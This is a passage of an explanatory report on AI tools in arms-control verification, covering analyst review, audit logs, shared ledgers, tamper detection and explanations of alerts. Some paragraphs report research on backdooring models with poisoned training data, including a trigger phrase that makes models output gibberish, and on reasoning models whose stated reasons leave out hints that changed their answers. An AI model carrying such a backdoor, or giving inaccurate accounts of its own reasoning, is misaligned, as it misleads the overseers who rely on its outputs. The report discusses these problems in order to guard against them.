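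Green is right that the agency should have to prove that its review works. The replies show that it sometimes can, but they don't justify assuming that analysts will provide useful oversight just because they can reject a recommendation.

### A review that could change the answer

The agency in the launcher example could start by having its analysts record an answer for each image before seeing the program's. It could remove the program's marks and mix the 105 flagged images with 105 unflagged ones, chosen at random from similar bases. An analyst who received only flagged images would know that the program had found something in each, even with the marks removed. With the mix, the analyst would have to search every image, and the unflagged ones would show whether the program misses things that people can see.

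The analyst also needs evidence beyond what the program used, such as a radar image or the other side's list of transfers. An analyst who has only the flagged image should say so when giving the answer.

The agency can test whether the reviews work by adding cases with known answers. Airports already do this with software that projects images of weapons into X-rays of ordinary luggage. The agency needs two kinds of test case. It could use old false alarms, such as cranes that it identified later, to catch analysts who accept alerts without looking at them, and pictures of real launchers copied onto images of other bases to catch those who dismiss alerts without looking.

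Few test cases are needed to detect an analyst who accepts alerts without looking. A careful analyst confirms 5% of false alarms, while one who accepts half of all alerts without looking confirms about 53%. If the agency planted ten false alarms and looked into the working conditions of anyone who confirmed three or more, it would identify the second analyst 96% of the time and wrongly suspect the careful one about 1% of the time. Planting ten launchers would also raise the share of real targets among the flagged images from one in 22 to about one in eight, which should make analysts less likely to miss them.

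Test cases can be dangerous if they are mistaken for real data. On 9 November 1979, computers at the North American air defence command showed a massive Soviet missile attack because data from an exercise had got into the live warning system. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no missiles. A launcher planted as a test would do less damage if it reached a minister's briefing, but somebody outside the review team still has to keep a list of the test cases and remove them before any assessment leaves the agency.

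The analyst has to examine 105 flagged images, 105 unflagged ones and 20 test cases. At 15 minutes each, these 230 images would take 57.5 hours, or just over seven working days. This is little work compared with the harm of a false accusation. But with the loose threshold from the earlier table, which produces 505 alerts, the flagged images alone would take about 126 hours. Whoever sets the threshold also decides how much time analysts have for each alert, and should have to provide the staff or accept fewer alerts.

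Analysts must be able to reject an alert without asking permission. A rejection should stop the alert from reaching diplomats as a finding, but it should not delete the alert, because one analyst's mistake could then hide a real violation. A second analyst can review a sample of the rejections. The agency should also make sure that rejecting alerts doesn't harm an analyst's career. If a supervisor questions every rejection and no confirmations, analysts will soon learn to confirm alerts to avoid trouble.

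Before making a public accusation, the agency could borrow the European rule on biometric matches and require two analysts to confirm the alert separately. If each has the same error rates as before and their errors are unrelated, they would both confirm 3.8 of the real violations and 0.25 of the false alarms. About 94% of the alerts they both confirmed would be real. But they would fail to confirm almost one in five of the violations the program had found. They would disagree on about ten alerts, however, which a third analyst could examine in a few hours.

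When analysts disagree, the decision-maker needs to know. In 2002, US intelligence agencies argued about aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to buy. Most thought the tubes were for uranium enrichment centrifuges. The Energy Department, which employed the government's centrifuge specialists, thought they were probably for something else, and the State Department's intelligence bureau agreed. The secret estimate recorded the dissent and who held it. The public version mentioned only that "some" specialists disagreed, without revealing that they included the government's centrifuge experts. The tubes turned out to be for artillery rockets. A record of dissent should therefore include the dissenter's expertise and reasons, and stay attached to the assessment until it reaches the minister.

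The hardest errors to review are those the software never flags. In the invented example, the 9,895 unflagged cases together contain an average of 0.25 violations, so checking 100 of them at random would have about a 0.25% chance of finding one. Random checks are still useful because they can reveal missed objects, which are much more common than missed violations. The agency in the launcher example already has a set of objects to check for, since the other side has declared where it keeps its 740 launchers, most of which are legal. If the program misses 10% of the declared launchers that analysts can see in the images, it will probably miss at least 10% of the undeclared ones, which somebody may have tried to hide.

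## Audit trails: reconstructing an alert and proving the record is intact

A parliamentary committee that wants to know how a crane was mistaken for a tenth launcher needs an audit trail, a protected record of data, software versions, outputs and human actions from which it can reconstruct the decision. Planted test cases don't help with this because they show only how well an agency's reviews work on average. After an accusation collapses, the people who made it have reasons to remember events in their own favour, so the agency has to create the record as it works, in a form that nobody involved can change undetected.

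### What the record has to hold

| Entry | In the launcher case | What nobody could establish without it |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data and their source | The original image file, the satellite and the time of its pass | Whether someone altered the image before the program examined it |
| Preprocessing | Cropping, sharpening and changes of resolution | Whether the processing distorted the crane's outline |
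| Model version | The model file itself and its installation date | Whether the version now in use has the same fault |
| Training-data description | Green, wooded bases, no deserts | Whether the developer could have warned the agency |
| Threshold | The value, who set it and when | Whether the agency had lowered it for this rival |
| Output and score | "Launcher", 0.87, and the marked area | Whether the program marked the crane or something beside it |
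| Access | Who opened which files, and when | Whether anyone looked at last month's images |
| Edits and dissent | Every draft, and each objection with its author | Who took out the objection |
| Wording passed upward | "Probable launcher, moderate confidence" | Whether the agency or the minister dropped the doubt |

The three versions of the launcher mistake described earlier had different causes: no desert images in the training data, an unopened file, and a minister who ignored the caveats. Without the training-data description, an inquiry would find a program with a good test score and an analyst who confirmed a crane, and would probably blame the analyst. Without the access entries, the analyst could falsely claim to have checked the older images, and an analyst who had checked them could not prove it. If nobody had kept the final wording, the minister could say the briefing sounded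 certain.

The agency should save the model file, not just its version number. If the developer has updated the program since the accusation, the new version may give the same image a different score, and investigators won't be able to tell whether the update fixed a fault or someone misreported the original score. With the old file, they can run the image again. The result may differ slightly on another computer, so the agency should decide in advance how large a difference it will accept. A language model that chooses its words partly at random may never repeat an answer, so the agency has to save the text that the analyst read.

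An inquiry into a missed launcher also needs the scores for images that raised no alert. These scores take little storage, about 100 megabytes for a million images if each line takes 100 bytes.

Records also have to outlast the dispute. In 2025, the IAEA's Board was still asking Iran about activities that had ended in the early 2000s. Few programs from that time still run on a modern computer, so an agency that wants to repeat an analysis after 20 years has to preserve the operating system and software libraries as well.

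### How to show that nobody has changed it

Protection can start at the sensor. A camera with a secret digital key can sign each image, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the image came from that camera and that nobody has altered it since. The test-ban treaty's monitoring stations sign their data this way. But a valid signature doesn't show that the scene was genuine, because a camera that works properly will also sign a picture of a fake launcher made of plywood.

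For the entries that follow, the usual tool is a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file of any size. If the calculation for each entry also includes the previous entry's code, the entries form a chain. A toy version with one number per entry shows how it works. The chain starts from zero, and each code is a remainder:

code = remainder when (7 × previous code + number) is divided by 97

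Some weeks after the accusation, a supervisor changes the time that the analyst spent on the image from four minutes to 14.

| Entry | Number | Original code | Code after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program's score, in hundredths | 87 | 87 | 87 |
| Minutes the analyst spent | 4, changed to 14 | 31 | 41 |
| Assessment's confidence, in per cent | 60 | 83 | 56 |

The change alters the code of the second entry and every later one. An investigator who has kept the original final code, 83, can tell that someone has tampered with the log. The toy version is easy to cheat, because adding 97 to any number leaves its code the same. With a standard hash function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same code.

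But a supervisor who controls the whole log can recalculate every later code and present a consistent chain that ends in 56, so someone outside the agency has to hold the final code. A trusted timestamp partly meets this need. An independent service signs the code together with the date, which proves that the log existed in that form by then. The timestamp doesn't prove that the entries are true, because an analyst who skipped a check can still record it as done before the service signs the code.

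The outsider could even be the accused state. A hash reveals almost nothing about a large image, so an agency could hand over its final code every day without exposing a secret. For a short entry such as a score, a rival could try every possible value until one gave the right code, but the agency can prevent this by adding a long random number to the entry before hashing it. After an accusation, the agency could reveal selected entries, and the accused state could check that they were the originals. Sébastien Philippe, Alexander Glaser and Edward Felten proposed a related scheme in 2019 for declarations of nuclear weapons, in which a state would commit to a complete declaration at the start and reveal it in stages as trust grew.

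A chain also can't reveal that an entry was never made. If the sensor numbers each image, a gap in the numbers shows that an image is missing. The agency can also set its system to keep an alert open until a named person closes it.

### Trials with shared ledgers

A distributed ledger is a hash chain with copies at several organisations, which follow agreed rules for adding entries. It suits nuclear accounting fairly well because plant operators, national regulators and the IAEA already keep separate records of the same material.

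Finland's nuclear regulator, STUK, developed a prototype called SLAFKA with the University of New South Wales and the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute. They launched it in March 2020. It models an imaginary country with two power companies, an underground store for spent fuel and three regulators. According to the Stimson Center's *DLT Prototype for Nuclear Materials Control*, a facility can see only the material it holds and material on its way to it. A facility receiving a batch can't change the batch's details before accepting it. Any change to a batch clears the mark that shows a regulator has verified it. Users correct a mistake by adding an entry, because they can't edit old ones.

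Old entries matter especially in Finland, which plans to fill its underground fuel store over about 100 years. Once the fuel is more than 400 metres down, inspectors can't go and count it, so they will have to rely on the records.

SLAFKA handled the main transactions in Finnish nuclear accounting and produced reports in the required formats. It could also let regulators follow changes as operators enter them, whereas they now wait 30 to 60 days for a report. But the prototype left out confirmation by other participants, which makes a shared ledger hard to cheat. Only the participant proposing a transaction confirmed that it was valid, so in theory a dishonest participant could have approved its own invalid entry. The developers had not designed SLAFKA to be secure, so the trial provides evidence that such a system is usable but little evidence about whether it would resist an attack.

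Pattengale and Farley (2019), in *Prototype Distributed Ledger Technology of UF6 Cylinder Tracking in Ethereum*, tested whether a ledger could handle the volume of data. Working at Sandia National Laboratories, they simulated 75,000 shipments and receipts of uranium hexafluoride cylinders among 11 facilities, about half a year's traffic worldwide, and the ledger handled them easily. They acknowledge that an ordinary database could do essentially everything the ledger does, but say the ledger is valuable because it makes it harder for a facility to hide a diversion by manipulating shared records.

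Their prototype did not address confidentiality, although they blame many of the gaps in today's tracking on facilities' reluctance to trust any single party with shipping data. They suggest that a facility could publish encrypted details of a shipment with a signed, readable statement that it has taken place, and reveal the details only after an incident. An agency could use the same method to commit itself to the date and score of an alert without showing anyone the image.

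Two other projects address mismatches between what senders and receivers report. *Transit Matching Blockchain Prototype* (Frazar, Joslyn and colleagues, 2019), from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, covers nuclear material. *MATCH 2.0* (Vestergaard, McAllister and colleagues, 2025) covers the chemical trade, where three-quarters of the dual-use transfers that states declared for 2023 had discrepancies. MATCH 2.0 would also let independent verifiers hold copies of the ledger, according to the Stimson Center. A shared ledger can quickly show that an exporter declared ten tonnes and the importer eight, but someone still has to find out which figure is right.

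For national monitoring, an agency probably doesn't need a shared ledger. It writes all the entries itself, so a signed log, with a copy of the final code held outside the agency, provides most of the protection. A shared ledger is more useful when several states enter data and none trusts another to keep the record.

### Equipment that both sides must trust

Treaty inspectors faced a similar problem with radiation detectors long before anyone proposed using AI. Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems*, distinguish authentication from certification. In authentication, the inspector gains confidence that the equipment works as expected and that nobody has tampered with it. In certification, the host gains confidence that the equipment is safe near a weapon and doesn't store or transmit secrets. Each process can undermine the other.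 For example, a host that takes a detector apart to look for hidden transmitters can also alter it.

New START gave the host plenty of opportunity to tamper with inspectors' equipment. Inspectors who supplied their own had to send it, or copies of it, 30 days before an inspection. The host could partly dismantle the equipment during an eight-hour examination, with an inspector present, and stored it between visits. The inspectors mainly checked that the detector responded to a known radioactive source, and did little or nothing to test its software for tampering. This risk was tolerable because the detectors only counted neutrons, mostly to confirm that an object was not nuclear.

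A future treaty that counted warheads would need more revealing measurements. One way to protect the host's design secrets is an information barrier, a sealed device that measures the warhead but shows the inspector only a green or red light. Britain and Norway jointly built one in a project that began in 2007. The inspector's record then contains only the result, without the raw data an auditor would want for checking whether it was right.

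Vavrek and colleagues tried to detect tampering without opening the equipment. Before handing over a detector, the inspector runs it through a secret series of random settings and records the radiation spectrum for each one. When the host gives it back, the inspector repeats the series and compares the spectra, each of which has 1,024 channels:

difference = average over all channels of (first count − second count)² / (first count + second count)

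Radioactive decay is random, so the counts never match exactly, but with an untouched detector the result should be close to one. In one simulated attack, the host removes 10% of a weapon's nuclear material and changes the software to duplicate 10% of the detected gamma rays during the inspection. If the random settings include the detector's clock, a test may fall in that period. With 400 counts in each channel, the duplication would raise the result to about three.

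The method caught both kinds of tampering that Vavrek and colleagues tried. A hash of the analysis program would have missed them, because the attack changed a software library that the program loads, not the program itself. But this was a laboratory demonstration with a small caesium source, and the inspector would again have to choose a threshold. Vavrek and colleagues mention that machine learning might detect changes better, but they think states could more easily agree on the simple formula.

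A trained model creates the same conflict. Suppose two states agree to use the same program to count bombers in satellite images. Each needs to know that the other hasn't altered its copy, but may also worry that the model could leak information, since attackers can sometimes recover details of the training images from a finished model. A plant operator could have the same worry about a video-review model that safeguards inspectors trained on footage of the plant's halls.

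The states can store a hash of the agreed model file and check the file against it before each use. A legitimate update would also change the hash, so they would have to test and approve every new version or freeze the old one and accept its faults. They could run the same secret test images through both versions to see where the scores differ.

Neither check detects a fault that was in the model from the start. Someone who tampers with the training data can make a program ignore any launcher that carries a certain mark, and the hash would only confirm that the faulty model hasn't changed. Random tests rarely reveal such a fault. If the mark appears in one image in a million, 10,000 random test images have about a 1% chance of including it.

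An attacker may need to tamper with only a small amount of training data. In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 documents planted in the training data were enough to make language models produce gibberish whenever a chosen phrase appeared. The number was about the same for models with 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Gibberish is easy to notice, and an image classifier is a different kind of model, so the result doesn't show how easily someone could make one miss a launcher. It does suggest that an agency shouldn't rely on the size of its training set for protection. The agency can record where each training image came from and keep the images, so that an outside team can retrain the model without the suspect ones.

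### When the adversary supplies the evidence

A state can also deceive a detection program without tampering with it, and some modern military decoys are designed to do this. *The emerging AI battlespace* (He, 2026) cites a 2022 experiment in which Andrew Du and colleagues significantly reduced a program's ability to find cars in overhead images by putting printed patterns on or near the cars. Doing the same for missile launchers under a satellite is much harder, because weather, light and distance all interfere. An analyst may also notice a strange pattern that defeats the program, but only if the image reaches an analyst.

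Material in open sources is even easier to forge. *Evidence Poisoning*, a practitioner's essay by Dekens that uses invented cases, describes how one false claim can appear to have several sources. An anonymous account posts a picture, other accounts repost it, a low-quality website writes it up, and an AI search tool summarises them all as "several online sources". Sometimes the picture is genuine but several years old, or from another country.

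In the earlier example, an alert had a 4.5% chance of being real. Suppose that a news report about a launcher is three times as likely to appear if the launcher exists, and that the analyst finds five reports. If the reports are independent, the chance rises to about 92%. If all five copy one original, it rises only to about 12%, and if that original is a forgery, it stays at 4.5%. The record therefore has to show where each report came from, because a count of sources alone could make the alert look much more likely to be real than it is. The Reuters Institute's *AI is undermining OSINT’s core assumptions* likewise calls for transparent workflows in open-source research.

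Who answers for a successful deception depends partly on why the decoy was planted. If the accused state meant to mislead the other side's monitors, it has little ground to demand an apology. It may also have broken the treaty, since New START banned concealment that impeded satellite verification. But armies also use decoys to protect real weapons from attack, so an agency that monitors an army should expect decoys.

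If a third party forged the evidence to provoke a quarrel, the accused state is innocent and the forger may never be found, but the accuser is still responsible for acting on the evidence. Inside the accusing government, it is fair to judge each person by the checks they could have made. An analyst has a good defence if they traced five reports to one apparently sound source, but not if they counted the reports as five confirmations. If someone tampered with the training data, the developer has to explain how it protected the data, and the agency has to explain how it tested the model before accepting it.

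### Who could inspect the record

An inspector general, the internal watchdog of an American department or agency, is the easiest auditor to arrange. Inspectors general and their staff have security clearances, so they could read the complete log, including the image, and they report to Congress as well as to the head of their department. Their independence is less certain, because President Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general in January 2025, including those of the State and Defense Departments. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate them.

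A legislature can summon the minister, which an inspector general can't do, but it has to be willing to. In an essay quoted in Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *How Congress Can Stop Worrying and Learn to Govern the Bomb*, Representative John Garamendi writes that Congress has been "overly deferential to claims from the nuclear enterprise". Most members also lack the time and training to read a model's test results. A committee could hire specialists, or ask an audit office to rerun a sample of alerts each year and report how many it could reconstruct.

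Neither of these auditors works for the accused state, whereas a treaty body at least partly does, because the accused state is usually a member. The IAEA's member states already appoint an external auditor to examine its accounts and management, and they could extend that mandate to its software logs. The auditor would then need access to information that the Agency has promised to keep confidential, so the states might let the auditor test a sample and report the results without names.

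For a treaty between two rivals, a joint commission could examine the entries that both sides agreed to open. This would help with an honest misunderstanding about a crane, but the commission would be stuck if one side refused to open an entry. A third party accepted by both sides, such as a team from a neutral state, could instead visit the accuser's agency, rerun the alert on a computer with no outside connection, and tell both governments only whether the result matched the record and the accuser's public claim. The accuser would have to trust the team with its secrets, and the accused state would have to believe the team's answer.

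In September 2026, Daryl Kimball, head of the Arms Control Association, proposed independent audits of AI use in a related field, nuclear operations. Military officials in nuclear-armed states would report regularly on their use of AI tools and the steps they take to reduce the risks, and the audits would check that they follow best practice (Kimball, 2026, *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*). In July, Nobel laureates and other experts had called in Rome for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear operations (Clarke, 2026, *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*).

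Kimball's proposal doesn't name an auditor, and it deals with the use of nuclear weapons, so most treaty monitoring would fall outside it. The two fields overlap in places, such as the sensors on US GPS satellites that detect nuclear explosions for both military warning and treaty monitoring. If states extended the reports to verification, each would have to say which programs raise its compliance alerts, how it tests them and who reviews the output. A state could then learn about a tool and question its error rate before being accused, when nobody's reputation was at stake. Audits would reveal more than reports, because an agency can describe an excellent procedure that its analysts have no time to follow. Governments would probably agree to reports long before they agreed to let foreigners read their logs.

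### What a log leaves out

Even a perfect record covers only a reviewer's behaviour, not their thinking. The log may show that the analyst opened last month's images and spent 24 minutes on the case, but not whether they compared the vehicle's wheels in both images or accepted the score at once and left the case open. An answer recorded before the program's marks appear is much better evidence of independent judgement, although the analyst could still be guessing.

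Logging can also change the behaviour it records. If supervisors treat a short viewing time as a sign of carelessness, analysts will leave images open longer. Some analysts will stop writing down their doubts, and only mention them to colleagues, if a committee might later read them. An agency can reduce this risk by using the logs mainly to improve its procedures and by protecting people who recorded an honest mistake.

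The log is just as limited in what it shows about the program. An investigator with the original image, the model file and the settings can rerun the analysis and get 0.87 again. This proves that the score was genuine, but it doesn't show whether the program reacted to the length of the vehicle, the shed beside it or the shadow on the sand.

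## Explanations: what analysts, decision-makers and accused states need

Analysts, decision-makers and accused states need different explanations. An analyst needs one that reveals mistakes, such as a launcher score that came from a shadow, because the program will keep making them. A minister, who won't examine the image, needs to know how strong the evidence is and what else could account for it. The accused state needs enough detail to answer the charge, starting with the base, the day, the object and the rule it allegedly broke. A heat map, which colours the parts of an image that most affected the score, can help an analyst find a mistake. In a minister's briefing, it may only make a weak case look scientific, and a state that is cheating could use it to decide where to put camouflage nets.

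### Ways to explain an alert

One way to make a heat map is to cover a small square of the image, run the program again, record how far the score falls, and repeat for every square. If covering the vehicle lowers the launcher score from 0.87 to 0.80, but covering the shed lowers it to 0.35, the program is mostly recognising sheds and the analyst should distrust it.

A heat map shows which parts of an image influenced a program's output, but not why they mattered. Palmer, Mundhenk and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining neural network predictions of material strength*, faced this problem with a network that predicts a material's strength from microscope images of its crystals. Since people can't easily tell what matters in a highlighted crystal, the researchers matched the highlighted areas to textures that are easier to interpret. A highlighted vehicle is ambiguous too, because the program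 could be responding to its length, wheels or shadow. Some heat maps barely depend on what the program has learned. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's learned values with random ones, and some popular methods still produced almost the same map. Sandia National Laboratories noted in a report on cybersecurity that researchers had done little to check whether explanations accurately represent the model.

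Software can also show the analyst similar past cases. For a seismic alert, these might be the ten earlier events with the most similar waveforms. If nine of them were mine blasts, the analyst has good reason to check whether the new one was too. The method fails for the first violation of its kind, because the software still returns the ten nearest cases, however little they resemble the new one.

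A counterfactual is a small change to the input that would have prevented the alert. Researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, worked with Sandia on a model that looks for signs of diversion in data from a simulated plant for reprocessing nuclear fuel, though one of them thought it unlikely that anyone would use the approach soon (PNNL, 2022). For such a model, a counterfactual might be that there would have been no alert if one tank's reading had been 2% higher, so the inspector could check that instrument. With images, the smallest change is often useless. Altering some pixels too slightly for a person to notice can change the program's label from "launcher" to "lorry", which exposes a weakness in the program but reveals nothing about the vehicle.

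A calibrated probability matches how often the program is right, so about 87% of the objects that score 0.87 should be launchers. An agency can check this on images with known answers, but the result holds only for a similar mix of cases. If half the test images contained launchers, a score of 0.87 multiplies the odds by 0.87/0.13, or about 6.7. If only one in 100 vehicles at real bases is a launcher, the same score gives

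odds = (1/99) × 6.7 = 0.068

or a probability of about 6%.

Software that reads documents can cite its sources. PNNL's *EXPERT* project uses scientific papers and other public sources in several languages to track expertise relevant to nuclear proliferation worldwide. If such a tool reported that a centrifuge specialist had joined a pump factory, an analyst could check the specialist's papers and the factory's staff list. Even if both sources were genuine, the conclusion could be wrong because two engineers had the same name.

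Some models are simple enough to understand directly. Anyone can apply the rule that a very deep seismic event can't be a bomb. But if too few stations recorded the event, the depth estimate may be badly wrong, and someone applying the rule could dismiss a real explosion. Other signals don't fit a short rule. In *Explaining Neural Network Predictions for Functional Data Using Principal Component Analysis*, Goode, Ries and Zollweg (2020) worked on identifying the characteristics of explosive devices from the changing light in videos of explosions. They argue that when people can't interpret a model directly, they still need indirect explanations, especially for national security decisions.

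### When a language model gives its reasons

A language model can explain its answer fluently, but it generates the explanation in the same way as the answer, and the explanation is not a record of the calculation. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how one of the company's Claude models added 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had reached 95, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the one.

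Another Anthropic team that year tested reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. The researchers put a hint in each question. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time. Newer models may do better, but an agency would have to test the ones it uses.

In verification, the hint could be an analyst's remark that "this looks like a launcher". The model might agree because of the remark but give the number of wheels as its reason. The analyst can test this by submitting the image again without the remark. If the answer changes, the model's explanation left out the effect of the remark.

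People also give reasons that didn't drive their choices. In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They strongly favoured the pair on the right, but none of them mentioned its position when asked why. An agency should therefore check a stated reason against the image, whether it comes from a person or a model.

### PNNL's work on explainable AI

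In PNNL's *Explainable AI* (2021), the scientist Mark Greaves gives scarce data as a main reason for work on explaining AI for nuclear nonproliferation. Data on nuclear weapons development are sparse, while Amazon has massive data on its customers. A mistaken probability that a country has a nuclear weapon is also a far bigger problem than a recommendation for the wrong lawn mower. Explanations would let people check a program's conclusions and use their own expertise to make up for gaps in its training.

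PNNL's *Decoding the “Black Box” of AI to Tackle National Security Concerns* (2021) tells the story of a program that seemed to distinguish huskies from wolves. It had learned to distinguish indoor from outdoor photographs, because most of the huskies were indoors. PNNL's Tom Grimes wants explanation tools to verify that a network relies on the right features. In *Explanation of Unintended Radiated Emission Classification via LIME* (2020), Grimes, Church and colleagues had already applied one such tool, LIME, to a program that classifies the signals electrical devices give off unintentionally. LIME repeatedly changes parts of one input and fits a simple model to the resulting scores.

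Grimes and his colleagues later used what they had learned to build another network. PNNL's *Sidestepping the Thin Data Problem in National Security* (2021) describes an experiment in which a network had to determine how people were using an instrument on the laboratory's campus. The background signals changed constantly and differed between an isolated setting, a laboratory one door away and an adjacent building. The team trained the network to ignore patterns that also reflected the background. It did worse than before on the training data, but over several runs on real data it made about 25% fewer errors than a conventional system.

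The article doesn't give either error rate, so the improvement could be from 40% to 30% or from 4% to 3%. It is also a laboratory's account of its own work at one site. The experiment supports using explanations to find and remove faults in a program, but it did not test whether an explanation helps an analyst judge an alert.

Another approach is to build expert knowledge into the model. *Report on Next-Gen AI for Proliferation Detection Workshop* (Borders, Glenski and colleagues, 2021) describes a network that links each base frequency to its harmonics, the multiples of that frequency, instead of linking everything to everything. An engineer can see from the design what kind of pattern the network is built to detect. The report warns of "spectacular failures" from models that rely on data without such knowledge, but adds that AI doesn't have to be perfect to be helpful.

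### Do explanations help the analyst?

A confidence rating is the simplest explanation a program can give. In a Sandia study, *Evaluating the Impact of Algorithm Confidence Ratings on Human Decision Making*, Jones, Trumbo and colleagues compared several kinds of rating in a visual search task. Random ratings probably harmed people's performance, while other ratings were probably better than none at keeping accuracy up over time. Accurate ratings helped no more than ratings that were too high or too low. Perhaps people mainly used the ratings to see which of the program's marks deserved a closer look, and a program that is always overconfident can still rank its marks correctly. But a minister deciding whether the evidence justifies an accusation needs the rating itself to be accurate.

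Kunar, Montana and Watson (2024), in *Increasing transparency of computer-aided detection impairs decision-making in visual search*, found that accurate information about a detection aid can make people worse at using it. They tested 645 people on 200 mammograms, 12 of which contained a cancer. Red boxes marked 33%, 67% or 83% of the cancers, depending on the group, and the researchers told half of these groups the figure. A control group saw no boxes. Knowing the figure didn't change how many cancers people missed. It led to more false alarms in the 33% and 67% groups, but not in the 83% groups.

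Kunar and colleagues suggest that people who knew the figure may have trusted the boxes too much or, conversely, made too little use of a tool they knew was poor. The second explanation fits the results better. Three-quarters of the healthy images had no box, so the absence of a box was a useful sign of health. Yet people who knew that the tool found only 33% or 67% of cancers raised about as many false alarms as the control group, as if they had ignored the tool.

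The figure was also incomplete. Even the boxes that found 83% of the cancers marked 48 harmless areas along with ten cancers, so only 17% of the boxes were right, and the researchers didn't tell the participants this. Sandia's letter-search experiments suggested that agencies should tell reviewers the software's error rate. The mammogram results suggest that agencies should tell reviewers both what share of targets the software finds and what share of its marks are right, and should test how reviewers use this information. The participants had no medical training, so trained analysts might react differently.

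Longer explanations can make automation bias worse. In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Document Classification Decisions on Human Decision-Making*, Stites, Howell and Baxley (2023) tested 14 specialists who check documents for classified information. In some trials, a machine-learning tool wrongly labelled a classified paragraph "unclassified" and supported this with a score, a list of terms and highlighted words. The specialists' accuracy was then 25% lower than without help. When a rule-based tool made the same mistake without an explanation, their accuracy didn't fall significantly. The tools differed in other ways, so the explanation may not be the only cause. But Stites, Nyre-Yu and colleagues found in *Sage Advice* that people were also more likely to go along with a program that had missed a spam email when it gave them more explanation.

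Explanations worked better in a second experiment with classified documents. Seven specialists read complete documents of up to 113 pages, using a rule-based tool that linked its suggestions to the relevant passages and to rules in the classification guide. Correct suggestions doubled their accuracy on classified documents and saved 42% of their time, while wrong ones made no clear difference. These estimates are rough because only seven people took part.

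The husky story comes from another case in which explanations helped, although the original differed from PNNL's version. In 2016, Marco Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad program to tell wolves from huskies, using pictures in which only the wolves had snow behind them. Ten of 27 students trusted the program after seeing a sample of its answers. Only three did once they had also seen which parts of the pictures it relied on. In 2023, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations of an AI system's route through a maze reduced people's overreliance on the system when the maze was hard and the explanation made the route easier to check.

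The useful explanations gave people something they could check faster than they could do the whole task themselves. An analyst who gets a link to a passage can read it and see whether the rule applies. A list of harmless terms from a secret paragraph can't show that the paragraph contains no secret, but it makes the tool look thorough. Ribeiro's students also had an easier job, because they were judging the program as a whole and a few pictures with snow in them were enough to reveal its flaw. Agencies should therefore use heat maps mainly for testing programs, and give analysts links to evidence they can check.

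### What the minister needs to see

In 1951, a US intelligence estimate said there was a "serious possibility" that Soviet allies would attack Yugoslavia that year. Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible for it, later asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. US intelligence agencies now define such words as ranges of probability. For example, "likely" means 55% to 80%.

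The minister also needs to see the alternatives. For the tenth launcher, the assessment could include a table like this one, with invented figures:

| What the vehicle may be | Chance | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| An unreported launcher | 55% | Order a radar image from another angle |
| A launcher the program had already counted | 20% | Compare the times and positions in both images |
| A crane | 20% | Open last month's images of the shed |
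| A decoy | 5% | Watch whether the vehicle ever leaves the base |

A minister who reads only the first row of the table may call the vehicle a likely launcher and make the accusation. The full table shows that the accusation has a 45% chance of being wrong and that opening some old images could remove much of that risk.

### Explaining without giving away the sensor

In December 1995, the US ambassador to India showed Indian officials satellite photographs of preparations for a nuclear test. India postponed the test, but the photographs probably helped it learn what the satellites could see. Indian engineers hid the preparations for the May 1998 tests so well that US intelligence missed them. In August 2019, President Trump posted a sharp photograph of a failed Iranian rocket launch, and amateur satellite watchers soon identified the secret satellite that had taken it.

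Disclosing how the program works may be even riskier. A counterfactual such as "no alert if the vehicle is more than 20 metres from the shed" would show a state how to avoid detection. But an accused state can check its own records if it knows where and when the other side saw an unreported launcher, regardless of whether a program or a human analyst spotted it. It needs access to the program only if the case depends on the program's output.

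| Compromise | What the accused state gains | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Declassified summary | The place, date and rule in question | It can't examine the evidence |
| Sharing with a trusted body | An outside check of the secret evidence | It may not trust the body or its source |
| Commercial image | Evidence that its own experts can examine | The image may be less sharp or show another day |
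| On-site clarification | A chance to show what is really there | It may have to reveal its own secrets |

A summary can be too vague to help, as when Russia replied that it couldn't tell which cruise missile the United States meant. The European Court of Human Rights considered a similar problem in a 2009 case about terrorism suspects in Britain. The suspects couldn't see the secret evidence, but lawyers with security clearance could challenge it for them. The court required the government to go beyond general assertions and give each suspect enough detail to instruct the lawyer effectively. The ruling doesn't govern disputes between states, but its standard would suit them.

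Sharing evidence with a trusted body can convince its members without convincing the accused state. In February 1993, the IAEA showed its Board US satellite images of North Korean sites that seemed to contain hidden nuclear waste. Washington would not publish the images, but the Board could examine them and backed the Agency's demand to inspect the sites. North Korea refused, accused the Agency of relying on a hostile state's intelligence, and announced in March that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

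A site visit can settle more than a summary or an image. In 1998, US intelligence suspected North Korea of building an underground nuclear facility at Kumchang-ri. After months of talks and a promise of food aid, an American team visited the site in May 1999 and found empty tunnels poorly suited to a reactor. The accuser should probably begin with a precise private summary and a commercial image if one exists, since these are easy to provide, and ask for a visit only if the reply leaves a serious doubt.

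### Should governments bar tools that nobody can explain?

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, wrote in 2019 that people should use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain opaque ones. She argued that a separate explanation can't match an opaque model's behaviour in every case, and that readable models are often just as accurate. The experts at the IAEA's 2025 workshop also preferred transparent models. A government that applied Rudin's view strictly would keep opaque tools out of compliance judgements.

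The same year, the philosopher Alex John London argued that good test results can justify relying on a medical tool that nobody fully understands. Doctors prescribed aspirin, for example, for about 70 years before anyone discovered how it worked.

His argument works for a program that finds bombers on airfields. An agency can test it on thousands of images with known answers, and an analyst can look at each aircraft it finds. The argument fails for a program that estimates whether a state has a secret weapons programme, because there are too few known cases for a proper test and an analyst can't check the estimate by looking at an object.

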